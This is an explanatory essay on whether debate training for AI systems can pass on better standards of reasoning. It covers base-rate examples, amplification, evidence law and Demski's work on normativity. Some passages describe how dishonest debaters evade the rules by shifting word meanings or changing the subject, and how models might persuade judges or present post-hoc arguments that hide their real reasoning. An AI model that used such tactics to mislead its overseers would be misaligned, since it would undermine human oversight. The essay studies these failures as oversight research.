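# Whether debate training gives AI systems better standards of reasoning

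## Debate, reasoning standards and the claim in question

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems in which two systems argue about a question before a judge, whose verdict sets the reward that trains them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a method of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. The usual question about debate is whether it leads to true answers. Around the start of 2021, Rohin Shah, who writes the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, made the further claim that when people learn something new about what good reasoning looks like, a system that trains by debate can absorb the improvement.

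Supervision gets harder as tasks do. A person can label an image, and a system can copy the labels. A person cannot do a robot's backflip but can recognise a good one, and so can score the robot's attempts. On still harder tasks, people can neither do the work nor judge the result, because an answer may have a flaw too subtle for them to spot. A system could be trained to point out flaws, but someone would still have to decide whether an alleged flaw is real, and the objection may have a flaw of its own. In debate, two systems continue this exchange, attacking each other's arguments until they reach a point that the judge can settle.

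### The debate game

In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They may give the same answer, since neither has to defend a falsehood. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum (one debater's gain is the other's loss), so each debater aims only to raise its own chance of winning.

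Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before anyone mentioned passports, and then sure of Alaska before anyone mentioned the expedited service.

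The full case for either destination is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large to read, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can watch one game between two Go professionals and guess who is better. Because the judge follows only one path, optimal debaters can in theory settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class in complexity theory, before a judge with modest computing power. Following a single path also makes debate stricter than ordinary conversation. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses, and one refuted point can defeat a case whose other points were good.

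Beth Barnes, who had run trials at OpenAI with people playing the debaters, said in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan that a winning answer deserves trust only if the loser was playing well and raising all the relevant criticisms. A verdict on one debate therefore proves little, and training has to produce debaters that play this well. Both debaters are usually copies of one model, which plays against itself repeatedly, and each copy has to improve because the other does. Human time is expensive, so a second model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and decides most of the debates. Barnes added that developers might have to keep updating this second model as the debates got better.

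The hope behind debate training depends on an assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this holds, they expect honesty at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning every pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing only their own. A commenter on the forum post *Synthesizing amplification and debate* pointed out that self-play is the reason to expect training to reach the equilibrium, and therefore the reason to study the equilibrium and ignore how training gets there.

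Whether lying is harder depends on the judge, and Irving and colleagues treat this as a question for experiment. They worry about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by how well it fits their existing beliefs instead of by its logic. Filan raised a related worry with Barnes, that very capable systems would find arguments that people consider extremely convincing but shouldn't. Barnes agreed this was a problem but thought careful rules could fix much of it.

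In this design, nobody needs to run the debate after training. The model states its answer and stops. This matters a great deal for Shah's claim because whatever debate has done for the model's reasoning has to last without an opponent or a judge.

### Preference learning, amplification and HCH

Preference learning trains a model on people's choices between pairs of its answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, usually by giving each answer a score *r* such that the probability of preferring A to B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). The main model then trains to produce answers with high scores. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes preferences as "what we reach for when there is no right answer", as when people choose between two poems. Developers also collect comparisons on questions that do have right answers, and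 there the scores reflect which answers people prefer, whether or not they are correct. Debate also relies on human choices, but an opponent speaks before the person chooses.

Amplification trains a model to match a person who answers questions with the help of copies of the model. In Barnes's description, a model first learns to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then answers a larger question by giving parts of it to that model and combining the results. A new model learns to imitate this team of person and model, then becomes the helper in the next round. Amplification trains a model to reduce the gap between its own answer and the team's, while debate trains it on a reward for winning. *Synthesizing amplification and debate* proposes using both training signals at once, in debates between such teams.

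HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the ideal limit of amplification. It describes a person who can put subquestions to copies of themselves, each of whom can do the same, without end. For the holiday question, one copy would look up the price of flights, another the climate and another the travel restrictions. Supporters trust the resulting tree because every node is a person trying to give a good answer. This may also limit HCH, since it reasons only as well as the person at each node can divide up a problem and use the answers that come back.

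### Reasoning standards and the claim

A reasoning standard is a rule or habit for telling good inferences from bad ones. One example is taking account of base rates, which are how common something is before considering any particular evidence. People often fall short of the standards they profess. Stupple and Ball (2014), in *The intersection between Descriptivism and Meliorism in reasoning research*, describe a "rationality paradox" in which people are highly intelligent, yet their thinking shows errors and biases when psychologists measure it against a norm.

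Researchers disagree about which norm to measure reasoning against. The philosopher Aliya Dewey, in *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks*, notes that any number of norms can sort the same answers into correct and incorrect, with no obvious principled way to choose among them. Some psychologists would give up norms altogether for this reason, while Stupple and Ball would keep them. In *Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), treats a rule as very likely to apply in typical cases but able to fail in others, and allows that teachers may give mistaken feedback. So a standard counts as better if people, on reflection, would rather reason by it than by their previous one, even if it is imperfect.

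A system has adopted a standard when it reasons by that standard on new questions, with no opponent or judge present. A judge's verdicts can become more accurate without this happening, as an experiment in the original debate paper shows. Language models in 2018 could not yet argue well in prose, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture. Given random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, choosing them by searching ahead as a chess program does. The honest player won on 88.9% of the pictures. The classifier was the same in both conditions, and it did better because an honest player chose half of the pixels. Debate can evidently improve a judge's verdicts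 without changing its standard, which is useful but falls short of what Shah claimed.

Shah made his claim in a discussion of Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II*, which sketches a training scheme where question-answering systems help to choose and evaluate their successors. Demski wanted the scheme to accept process-level feedback, which concerns how a system arrives at an answer rather than whether the answer is right. He contrasted it with proposals that rely more on imitating people. His system would try to incorporate whatever people could say about what better reasoning would look like. Shah replied that the same was true of learning from comparisons, amplification and debate, though he agreed that it was not true of pure imitation. He did not explain how debate would do this.

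Demski disagreed about preference learning. People know that their comparisons go wrong in certain ways (he mentioned the story that courtroom judges are harsher just before lunch), and he saw no way for the method to use that knowledge. Elsewhere in the discussion he criticised the usual model of human choice, in which people pick better options more often than worse ones. The scoring formula for preference learning is the two-option version of that model. When errors outnumber correct responses, as they do in many of the situations that psychologists of bias study, a system that relies on the model will treat the common error as the preferred answer. Demski thought amplification had the property "in spirit", but that the person inside the process would still have to come up with the strategies for correcting bias. His reply did not address debate, so Shah's claim about that method went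 unanswered.

The exchange grew out of an older argument over whether alignment first needs a formal theory of rationality. MIRI had long worked on what it calls highly reliable agent designs (HRAD). Much of this research is mathematical, and its subjects include decision theory, counterfactual reasoning and uncertainty about logical facts. *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* sorts the arguments for this research by how much theory they require. A modest argument is that researchers will probably get alignment wrong while they are confused about how AI systems reason, and that even an imprecise theory would help. A more ambitious argument is that researchers need a theory precise enough to build an agent from the ground up. Demski's position, as the post quotes it, is close to the modest argument. He doubts that there is one true rationality out in the world to discover,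 but he finds safety work "fairly hopeless" while researchers remain so confused.

The critics raise different objections. Shah expected theories of rationality to stay too imprecise to support anything built several layers above them. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate training, saw reasons to expect the details of good reasoning to be messy. Daniel Dewey doubted that even an exact axiomatic theory would be practical to apply to real systems.

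Shah's claim about debate bears on how much developers need to settle about standards of reasoning before training begins. If a training method can absorb corrections to its standards as people find them, developers can start with rough rules and improve them as they go. If the method fixes in place whatever the judge believed during training, getting the standards right beforehand matters much more.

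### A test result, argued twice

Suppose 1% of people have a condition. A test catches 90% of those who have it and wrongly flags 9% of those who do not. A woman without symptoms tests positive at a routine screening. How likely is she to have the condition?

Alice answers 90%. Bob answers about 9%. A judge who ignores base rates will side with Alice at once, because the test catches 90% of cases and 90% therefore sounds right. Bob asks the judge to picture 1,000 people like this woman. Ten of them have the condition, and nine of those ten test positive. Of the other 990, about 89 test positive as well. That makes about 98 positive results, of which nine are real. In symbols:

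P(condition | positive) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.99) = 0.0090 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092

Alice has mixed up the chance of a positive test given the condition with the chance of the condition given a positive test. If she keeps defending 90%, Bob can narrow the dispute to one simple calculation, the number of healthy people whom the test flags, which the judge can do on paper. Debate works here as its inventors, Irving and colleagues, hoped. But they warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and for arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, they suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point.

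Now change one fact. The woman has symptoms, and her doctor has referred her to a specialist clinic where 30% of the patients have the condition. Assume that the test errs at the same rates as before. Bob repeats his argument word for word, with the 1,000 people, the nine and the 89, and again arrives at 9%. His arithmetic is correct. His base rate is a real figure too, but it describes the general population, and this woman comes from a group in which the condition is thirty times as common:

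P(condition | positive) = (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.09 × 0.70) = 0.270 / 0.333 ≈ 0.81

Alice's 90% is now much nearer the truth than Bob's 9%, even though Bob reasoned more carefully. A judge who learned from the screening case to insist on base rates has, if anything, become easier to fool. Alice can still win by objecting that Bob took his figure from the wrong group, but she has to notice the mistake first, and the judge has to see why the clinic's figure fits better. That will not always be as clear as it is here, because any patient belongs to many groups at once, by age, sex, symptoms and clinic, and each has its own rate.

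The two cases separate three questions that the claim about debate combines. One is whether the better-reasoned argument wins. In the screening case, it wins if the judge can follow some arithmetic. In the clinic case, the bad argument has the same form, tone and numbers as the good argument in the screening case, so a judge who relies on those signs will reward it.

Even if the better argument consistently wins, the trained model may not reason that way by itself, because training rewarded winning and more than one habit could have earned the reward. The model might have learned to work out the base rate whenever it matters, to give low figures after positive medical tests, or to bring up base rates only when an opponent could exploit the omission. These habits look alike in the training debates, but they lead to different reasoning when the model has no opponent and faces a new question,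 such as how likely it is that a payment flagged by a bank's software is fraudulent.

A standard of reasoning may be hard to improve after training. "Take base rates into account" is a better rule than ignoring them, and "use the base rate of the group that fits the case" is better still. People may arrive at the second rule only after they have used the first to train a model and the stand-in that predicts the judge's verdicts. They then have to correct the verdicts, the stand-in and the model, and by that time the model may be very good at winning with arguments like Bob's.

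## The case that debate passes on better standards

Shah did not explain how debate would incorporate a better standard of reasoning, but other researchers had already published most parts of an explanation. Daniel Dewey published one part in 2017, when he led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, which had made a grant to MIRI. To assess the value of MIRI's search for a formal theory of rationality, Dewey compared it with an approach he called "learning to reason from humans", which he thought was more promising.

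### Endorsement without a finished theory

Most AI systems learn to make decisions as a by-product of training for something else, such as a high score in a game. Dewey wanted to train the reasoning itself, so that a system would reason as people do in demonstrations, or in ways that people approve of. Such a system could still reach a very harmful decision, but only through steps that people endorse.

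Some of the reasoning people endorse is formal, like probability theory and the parts of decision theory that researchers know how to write down. A lot of it consists of rules of thumb and sanity checks, which people use when they aren't sure which formal theory is right. In the clinic case, Bayes' theorem supplies the arithmetic but doesn't determine which group's base rate to use. A doctor who says "don't apply figures for healthy people to patients who were referred here" has no general theory of how to choose the group. A system that learns from what people endorse could learn the doctor's rule along with the theorem, even before anyone has worked out that general theory.

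Dewey drew heavily on Paul Christiano, who argued that even a rough idea of what people want is enough to make a system ask them questions and avoid manipulating them. Christiano expected those habits to lead to better behaviour over time. If the same is true of reasoning, a rough standard might be good enough to begin with, provided that it leaves the system open to correction.

Dewey was 75% confident that research of this kind was more promising than MIRI's. He gave MIRI's research about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned systems if it matured and researchers did little other alignment work, and about 10% once he allowed for the alternatives. He put question marks after some of his numbers and called his own arguments "pretty loose". He also listed reasons he might be wrong. Learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to work with than formal ones in a system far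 more powerful than a person, and hardly anyone had tried. Some of MIRI's topics, such as uncertainty about logical facts, might turn out to be necessary anyway.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied that some design mistakes look small when people make them but are very hard to undo. His example was an early 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. Soares was writing about AI design in general, but a flawed standard of reasoning could be this type of mistake, with many later habits built on it.

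Dewey's argument also does not apply directly to debate, which he did not discuss. He wanted people to approve the reasoning, whereas a debate judge picks a winner. Irving and colleagues point out that feedback in debate concerns the whole game, while in amplification it concerns each step. Dewey's argument therefore supports debate training only if debaters win by reasoning that people would endorse.

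### Debate as a way to learn reasons

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, argued that debate could pass on better standards of reasoning. Their paper *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes human values as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". If people are asked directly whether they prefer A or B, their answers will mostly reflect quick intuition, but they may answer better when asked which they prefer in light of a particular argument.

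Irving and Askell argue that people's direct answers fall short because people are biased, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions take more thought than anyone has time for. We can still imagine the answer a person would give after someone had pointed out their biases, with access to all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this end point reflective equilibrium, and they offer debate as a way to approximate it. But Irving and Askell doubt that there is a perfectly rational person inside the biased one, and they expect people to still disagree after reflection.

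In a talk in London in 2018, Askell explained why a system should learn people's reasons as well as their answers. If it learns that someone would rather eat an omelette than 1,000 hot dogs because people want only so much food at a meal, it can use that reason to answer many questions that nobody has asked. Debate is supposed to bring out such reasons. If two systems debate which bicycle someone should buy, and that person cares most about riding up the local hills, the system that mentions the hills should win. A system that often wins this way has presumably learned something about what matters to people.

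A judge's standards can also change during this process. Askell imagined the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, known for their work on cognitive biases, telling a judge that a decision was biased. A judge who doesn't want to be biased will revise the decision, and the revised decision becomes the training signal. Shah's claim requires this mechanism, in which the standard improves during training because a participant points out a fault and the judge agrees.

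Debate can pass on better standards only if the judge accepts them. Askell suggested that there may be a threshold of "rationality and goodness" above which debate strengthens people's better qualities and below which it strengthens their worse ones. Irving and Askell apply this idea to biased judges. A judge who is willing to adjust could end up giving unbiased verdicts, while one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed would reward debaters for confirming it. They say the threshold is only an intuition and may vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many.

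Because of that uncertainty, they proposed experiments with human debaters in place of language models, which could not hold a useful debate in 2019. The experiments would test whether honesty was the winning strategy for a given judge and task. The debaters would need practice, since an honest beginner might win only because the other beginner was bad at lying. One proposal built on a study in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 résumés, giving them White-sounding or African American-sounding names at random. The name changed an applicant's chance of a reply. The proposed experiment would test whether that bias shrank if a debater had to argue against the candidate aloud and an opponent could point out what the argument was based on.

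In one of their informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and never corrected it. In the next debate, the organisers let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater. These were two debates among colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how often judges succeed.

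Researchers have since run many of the experiments that were out of reach in 2019. Some test human judges, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors. Other experiments train models by debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, 2026) used mathematics problems, but it measured accuracy only by final answers, so a model could score well with flawed reasoning.

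### How a better standard gets into each method

Suppose developers trained a model under the rule "take base rates into account", and its judges accepted the base rate for the general population. People then settle on the better rule from the clinic case, which is to use the base rate for the relevant group. What has to happen before the model reasons by the new rule?

In preference learning, people compare pairs of answers again with the new rule in mind. The developers train a new reward model on these choices, then train the main model against it. The old comparisons get in the way. Say there are 900 of them on cases like the clinic's, and 80% favour Bob's answer of 9%. The developers add 100 new comparisons, 90% of which favour 81%. Altogether, 730 of the 1,000 comparisons still favour Bob's answer. Under the scoring formula for preference learning, the best-fitting gap between the two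 scores is

ln(730 / 270) ≈ 0.99

in favour of 9%. The new comparisons alone would give a gap of ln(90 / 10) ≈ 2.2 in favour of 81%. The developers therefore have to discard the old comparisons, relabel them or give them less weight. Nothing in the data marks them as mistakes, which is one reason why Demski, in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, asks for feedback that a system can reinterpret later.

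In amplification, the new rule changes how the person at each node works. Before, they might have asked a copy how common the condition is. Now they ask which groups the patient belongs to, then how common the condition is among people referred to this clinic. Irving and colleagues divide the method into posing subquestions, answering them and combining the answers, and people would have to demonstrate the posing and combining again. After the developers repeat the rounds of training, the rule applies throughout the tree, so the copy that looks up the clinic's figure will also check whether it covers patients of this woman's age.

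Developers can bring the rule into debate in much the same way as into preference learning. People learn the rule and judge new debates by it, and developers then retrain the model that predicts their verdicts, and then the debaters. Old verdicts cause the same trouble as old comparisons. Irving and colleagues also suggest ways to improve judges, such as teaching them, taking a majority vote, or giving more weight to people who do well on tests of belief bias. There is some evidence that the benefits of teaching can last. Irving and Askell cite forecasting research in which brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one to two years later. These methods could help the people who compare answers in preference learning just as much.

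Debate adds an opponent with a reason to bring up the new rule. Bob says 9%, and Alice gains if she can show that his figure comes from the wrong group. If she explains the rule well, the judge can accept it and give her the win without having heard of it before. In preference learning, somebody has to know the better rule before the comparisons can reflect it. In amplification, the person may learn the rule by asking a copy "How should I choose a base rate here?", but they have to think of asking. Demski made this complaint about amplification, and debate addresses it by having an opponent who can raise the rule unasked.

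Irving and colleagues note a similar advantage, which is that debate can work even if no person could find the right subquestion. They add that the advantage disappears if developers train amplification's questioner as an opponent of its answerer. So the benefit comes from having an adversary, which amplification can also have.

One win is not enough to change how the model argues. The next judge hasn't heard Alice's explanation, and most verdicts come from the stand-in, which learned from judges who accepted the general population's figure. Its predictions are least reliable for new kinds of argument, so people have to judge enough of these debates for it to learn that the argument wins. Training should then make the argument common, answers of 9% should start losing, and the model should learn to open with 81%. Irving and colleagues think it plausible that a strong model would go on countering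 its own arguments internally, which would be very close to adopting the standard. They offer this as a hope, and their experiment with pictures of digits could not test it.

Some standards are also hard to explain to a judge during a debate. Irving and colleagues warn that sophisticated reasoning may depend on methods people don't yet understand. A debater would have to convince the judge that such a method is sound, "which might prove to be impossible". Base rates are easier, since a judge can check them by counting people.

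Correlated evidence is a harder case, and one that comes up all the time. Suppose the woman at the routine screening tests positive twice. If the two results err independently of each other, her chance of having the condition rises from 9% to

(0.90² × 0.01) / (0.90² × 0.01 + 0.09² × 0.99) ≈ 0.50

If the second test repeats the errors of the first because something harmless in her blood sets off both, her chance is still 9%. Each positive result is real, so a debate about either one would find nothing wrong. The mistake is in how Alice combines them. Bob can challenge the assumption that two tests are independent, but when 200 studies share some methods and data, it is much less clear which single claim he should attack. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that existing protocols, including debate, have no good solution to this problem. People already know not to count the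 same evidence twice, but debate still can't reliably apply that standard.

### Putting a standard into the rules

Developers can also build a standard into the rules of a debate, so that it affects the outcome even if the judge never thinks about it. Barnes, Irving and colleagues at OpenAI did this in the second half of 2019, testing rules, finding out how dishonest debaters beat them, and revising them. The debaters were people arguing about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

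Free-form debates were far from reliable, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would pretend not to understand a question or change the subject. The team therefore made debaters break their answers into separate claims, and each new round had to settle one disputed claim from the round before. This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest debaters found they could still escape by changing what they meant by a word.

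Suppose a debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on either claim, they list the primes, giving 2, 3 and 5 for the first or 5 and 7 for the second. Each claim is true on some reading of "between", but the total counts 5 twice. The judge may never notice this if the debate examines only one claim.

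The team's remedy was cross-examination. A debater may question a separate copy of the opponent, which cannot communicate with the others, and quote the reply to the judge. The copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and the total is wrong. If it says no, the second claim is false. If different copies give different replies, the judge can see the contradiction. Judges already knew that words should keep their meaning throughout an argument, but they couldn't enforce this standard until the rules gave honest debaters a way to expose violations.

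Later proposals address the judge's own mistakes. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) suggests letting the debater who attacks a claim overrule a small share of the human answers, so that the other debater can win only with an argument that holds up despite some systematic human error. In preference learning, the people who compare answers get instructions, but there is no exchange of arguments to which rules like these could apply.

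A new debate rule can quickly change how a trained model argues, because it changes which arguments win. A model that keeps losing when it shifts the meaning of a word should stop doing it in debates. The 2019 trials could not show whether it would also stop when nobody can cross-examine it, because their debaters were people and the team trained no model.

### The example of evidence law

Courts have been revising rules for adversarial argument for much longer. Irving and colleagues call legal argument a useful analogy, because experts there explain technical matters to judges and juries who know little about them. The stated aim of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is "ascertaining the truth and securing a just determination". Under these rules, courts generally admit relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable.

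Most of the rules are exceptions to that presumption, and many exist because the people who decide the facts are fallible. Under Rule 403, a court may exclude relevant evidence when the danger that it will prejudice or mislead the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. An ideal reasoner would not need such a rule, since more evidence could only help, but real jurors give some kinds of evidence too much weight, and courts have learned from experience which kinds.

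To apply this to debate, developers could train debaters not to use arguments that tend to mislead people, or have a mediator remove these arguments before the judge reads the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly suggests letting debaters block types of claims that people tend to get wrong.

One objection is that evidence law serves other ends as well as truth. Attorney–client privilege keeps out relevant evidence to protect the relationship between lawyers and clients, and similar privileges protect married couples. Other parts of the legal system also give up some accuracy on purpose. Statutes of limitations do so to bring disputes to an end, and requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt frees some guilty people so that fewer innocent people go to prison. A rule's long survival is therefore weak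 evidence that it helps courts find the truth, and the people who revised it may have been wrong about what misleads juries. However, courts read the privileges narrowly because they keep out relevant evidence, and most of the exceptions respond to a known weakness in human judgement.

The analogy supports the claim that people can improve the rules of an adversarial process over time, and that better rules can lead to better verdicts. It gives much weaker support to the rest of Shah's claim, because a lawyer who learns not to offer misleading evidence in court may still be misled by the same sort of evidence at home.

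### Whether approval keeps a system at the human level

A system that learns to reason in ways people approve of may never reason better than they do. A reader raised this with Dewey, suggesting that people's approval might at some point stop helping a system meant to create the world they would want if they knew more and thought faster. Another commenter, who was working on a scheme of this kind, replied that a person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI system to do it in milliseconds. That system can then spend an hour on a task of its own and train a successor to do it in milliseconds, and so on. The person's approval matters at the start of the chain, and each later system puts more thought into the work than the one before.

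Debate strengthens the person in a different way. Irving and Askell observe that good enough judges can follow arguments they could never have come up with, just as a student can check a proof that took a mathematician years to find. Irving describes both methods as faster ways to evaluate an enormous computation. For debate, the computation is the whole tree of arguments, with people judging the end of every branch, and a single debate is a shortcut for evaluating that tree.

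On this picture, people benefit from far more thinking than they could do themselves, but they still judge the endings by their own standards. Irving accepts that systematic human bias would spoil the full computation, even if debate is a good shortcut to it. The full computation includes arguments about how to reason, so judges who are open to such arguments could finish with better standards than they started with. Judges who dismiss them would repeat the same mistake at every ending where it applies.

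UK AISI lists "good human input" among the assumptions that a safety argument based on debate must defend, and expects it to be one of the hardest to secure. Its sketch of such an argument leaves out questions that involve value judgements and covers only research on AI, where the team expects people to have less systematic bias. In the discussion of the sketch, the researcher Wei Dai objected that debaters could still push people into unfamiliar questions, where they have to rely on philosophy. He argued that philosophy is slow and that people who have accepted a bad philosophical idea are hard to talk out of it. This challenges Askell's picture of a judge who hears about a bias and corrects it.

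Irving was more hopeful, but his reply gives up part of Shah's claim. He compared the situation to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well within limits that began to show long before anyone had relativity or quantum theory. If AI systems found a better theory that debate couldn't convey to people, debaters might still persuade a judge that a question lies outside the range where the old theory has proved reliable. The system could then decline to answer it. Irving called this a cap on capability, because the AI systems would know the better theory but people couldn't use it.

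## The case that debate rewards answers and leaves reasoning uncorrected

Irving's cap applies when the judge can't follow a better theory. It doesn't help when the judge follows an argument easily, finds it convincing and is wrong. Two objections to Shah's claim start from this second case. The first is that a verdict rewards whatever persuades the judge, so training strengthens good reasoning only where it persuades better than bad reasoning that resembles it. The second is that the judge and the rules set the standard for a good argument. If that standard is flawed, training passes the flaw on to the debaters, and nothing inside the game corrects it.

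Demski raised neither objection in his reply to Shah, but his posts on what he calls normativity supply most of the argument for both.

### Learning without a gold standard

Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". In *Learning Normativity* (2020), he considers how a machine could learn it without a gold standard, meaning a measure good enough to treat as the truth.

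His main example is language. People make mistakes when they speak and write, so a child who copied everything would copy the mistakes too. Children learn correct usage anyway, from examples that are partly wrong and a few rules that usually hold. Their parents couldn't teach the full rules of grammar, because native speakers don't know them explicitly and linguists are still working them out.

Demski concludes that a learner can do better than its teachers. A system that only imitates people's writing should misspell words about as often as they do, but one that had learned what the writers were aiming at would spell perfectly, and its arguments would be "clear, correct, and compelling" wherever a text called for reasoning. Shah's claim holds only if something similar is possible in debate, where the teachers are fallible judges.

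Jérémy, who reviewed the post in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, thought language was an awkward example because it has no single correct usage. Journalists have various standards for handling facts, and what readers of fiction will accept depends on the genre, so someone who writes well in many settings follows many sets of norms. A lot of reasoning also requires different norms in different settings. A debater has to learn where each rule stops applying, as with base rates at the clinic, and a verdict on one case does little to teach that.

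Two of Demski's criteria concern mistakes by the teachers. "No perfect feedback" means that any label, rule or demonstration may be wrong. One remedy is to give feedback with a degree of confidence, such as labelling a picture as 90% likely to be a cat and 9% likely to be a dog, so that later evidence can outweigh the label. This helps less when people make systematic mistakes, so Demski also wants a system to be able to reinterpret feedback. For example, he notes that people who say they don't understand something often mean that they don't endorse it.

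In the basic debate game, a verdict is only a win or a loss. A judge could add "I'm 70% sure", but that wouldn't show whether the doubt was about the arithmetic, the choice of group or something Alice said at the start.

### What a verdict reinforces

In the comments on *Learning Normativity*, Demski explained how feedback can teach a system the wrong lesson. If a system trained on rewards builds a model of where its rewards come from, the most accurate model is the literal one, in which the reward comes from somebody pressing a button. Likewise, a system that learns from people's feedback will predict it best by assuming that the feedback exactly matches what people value. Demski calls this assumption mistaken but "predictively accurate". It rules out the possibility that someone has manipulated the people giving the feedback.

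Debate verdicts have the same weakness. Suppose judges decide 100 debates about medical tests, 90 about routine screening and ten about the clinic. The better-reasoned answer wins all 90 screening debates, but in all ten clinic debates the judges side with Bob's 9%. A learner might suppose that the better-reasoned answer wins nine times in ten and that judges otherwise slip at random. On that view, the probability of this exact run of verdicts is

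0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁵

The learner might instead suppose that the answer based on the general population's rate always wins. This second theory predicts all 100 verdicts with certainty. A third theory, that the judges are wrong about clinics, makes exactly the same predictions. The learner therefore can't determine from any number of further verdicts like these whether 9% is the right answer at the clinic or only the one that wins.

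If the ten mistakes had been scattered at random across the 100 debates, no simple rule would have predicted them, and the learner would have done well to treat them as noise. The mistakes that systems learn in training are the ones that follow a pattern. The model that stands in for the judge is especially likely to learn them, because developers train it on the mistaken verdicts too.

The debaters then adapt to those verdicts. Imagine a careful debater, who uses the base rate of the relevant group, against a habitual one, who always uses the general population's. In 70% of their debates, the case is a routine screening, both answer 9%, and each wins half the time. In the other 30%, the case comes from the clinic, and the careful debater has to explain why the clinic's figure fits better. If judges accept the explanation 40% of the time, the careful debater's overall rate of winning is

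0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47

and training will favour the habitual debater. If judges accept it 60% of the time, the rate is 0.53 and training will favour the careful one. The careful debater reasons equally well in both versions.

Irving and colleagues could reply that their central claim addresses this, because if lying is harder than refuting a lie, the careful debater should end up above 50%. But Bob isn't lying at the clinic, so Alice has to refute an honest mistake that looks like good practice. It would take experiments to find out how often judges accept her explanation.

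Even a correct verdict can reinforce bad reasoning. Demski wants process-level feedback because "we can point out problems with methodology" without finding anything wrong with the answer. Suppose a model has learned that the answers to puzzles about rare diseases tend to be around 10%. It answers 9% in the screening case, then writes out the calculation with 1,000 people because judges like it. The answer and the argument are both correct, but the model didn't use the argument to reach the answer. An opponent can attack only what the model writes, unless the rules also let it see the model's internal workings.

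Debate gives some feedback on process, because a bad step in a written argument can lose the game. But this feedback is limited because it comes through a win or a loss. If Alice wins with three sound points and one that counts the same evidence twice, the win rewards all four. The double counting hurts her chances only if Bob notices it and the judge agrees that it matters.

Losing a debate may not teach a model to reason better. Demski points out that a Bayesian learner can rule out a hypothesis on instruction as easily as on evidence, but learns very little from doing so. A learner might give 50% to using the relevant group's rate, 30% to always using the general population's rate, and 20% to always using the rate from the largest study. If a teacher rules out the general population's rate, the learner rescales the other two probabilities to add up to one. The largest-study rule then rises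 from 20% to about 29%, although it would fail at the clinic for much the same reason. Demski therefore asks for learned generalisation, in which the system works out which kinds of hypothesis are bad. Neural networks generalise from most feedback because many of their behaviours depend on the same internal weights, but a debater that loses with a bad argument might learn to avoid the error or only to hide it better.

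Demski makes a stronger version of this argument in a later post in the series, *Pointing at Normativity*. He calls feedback complete if trainers can use it to make any change they want to the system. He illustrates this with a model of reasoning in which programs bet on statements, as in a market, and the trainer can add any program. Feedback is partial if it covers only some things, such as rewards, and the system has to infer the rest. Demski argues that partial feedback never rules out every undesirable hypothesis. In reinforcement learning, one such hypothesis is that whatever the trainer will reward is good.

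Demski had earlier been more interested in whether his criteria were sufficient for alignment than in whether they were necessary. In the later post he calls complete feedback necessary for safety "in some sense" but nowhere near sufficient, because trainers still have to recognise what needs correcting. When a commenter asked him to spell out the mathematics, he agreed that his explanation was inadequate, so the argument is only an outline. By his definition, verdicts are clearly partial feedback. A debater can learn from them that an argument loses, but they can't rule out the hypothesis that a good argument is whatever the judge will accept.

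### A judge whom nobody in the game can correct

Training adjusts a system to reduce its loss function, a formula that measures how badly the system is doing. Demski's criterion of "no perfect loss function" is that people will never write one they would be happy to see a system pursue without limit. They could have the system learn what they value instead, but then they would have to specify how it should learn. If they had it learn how to learn, they would still have to specify how it should do that.

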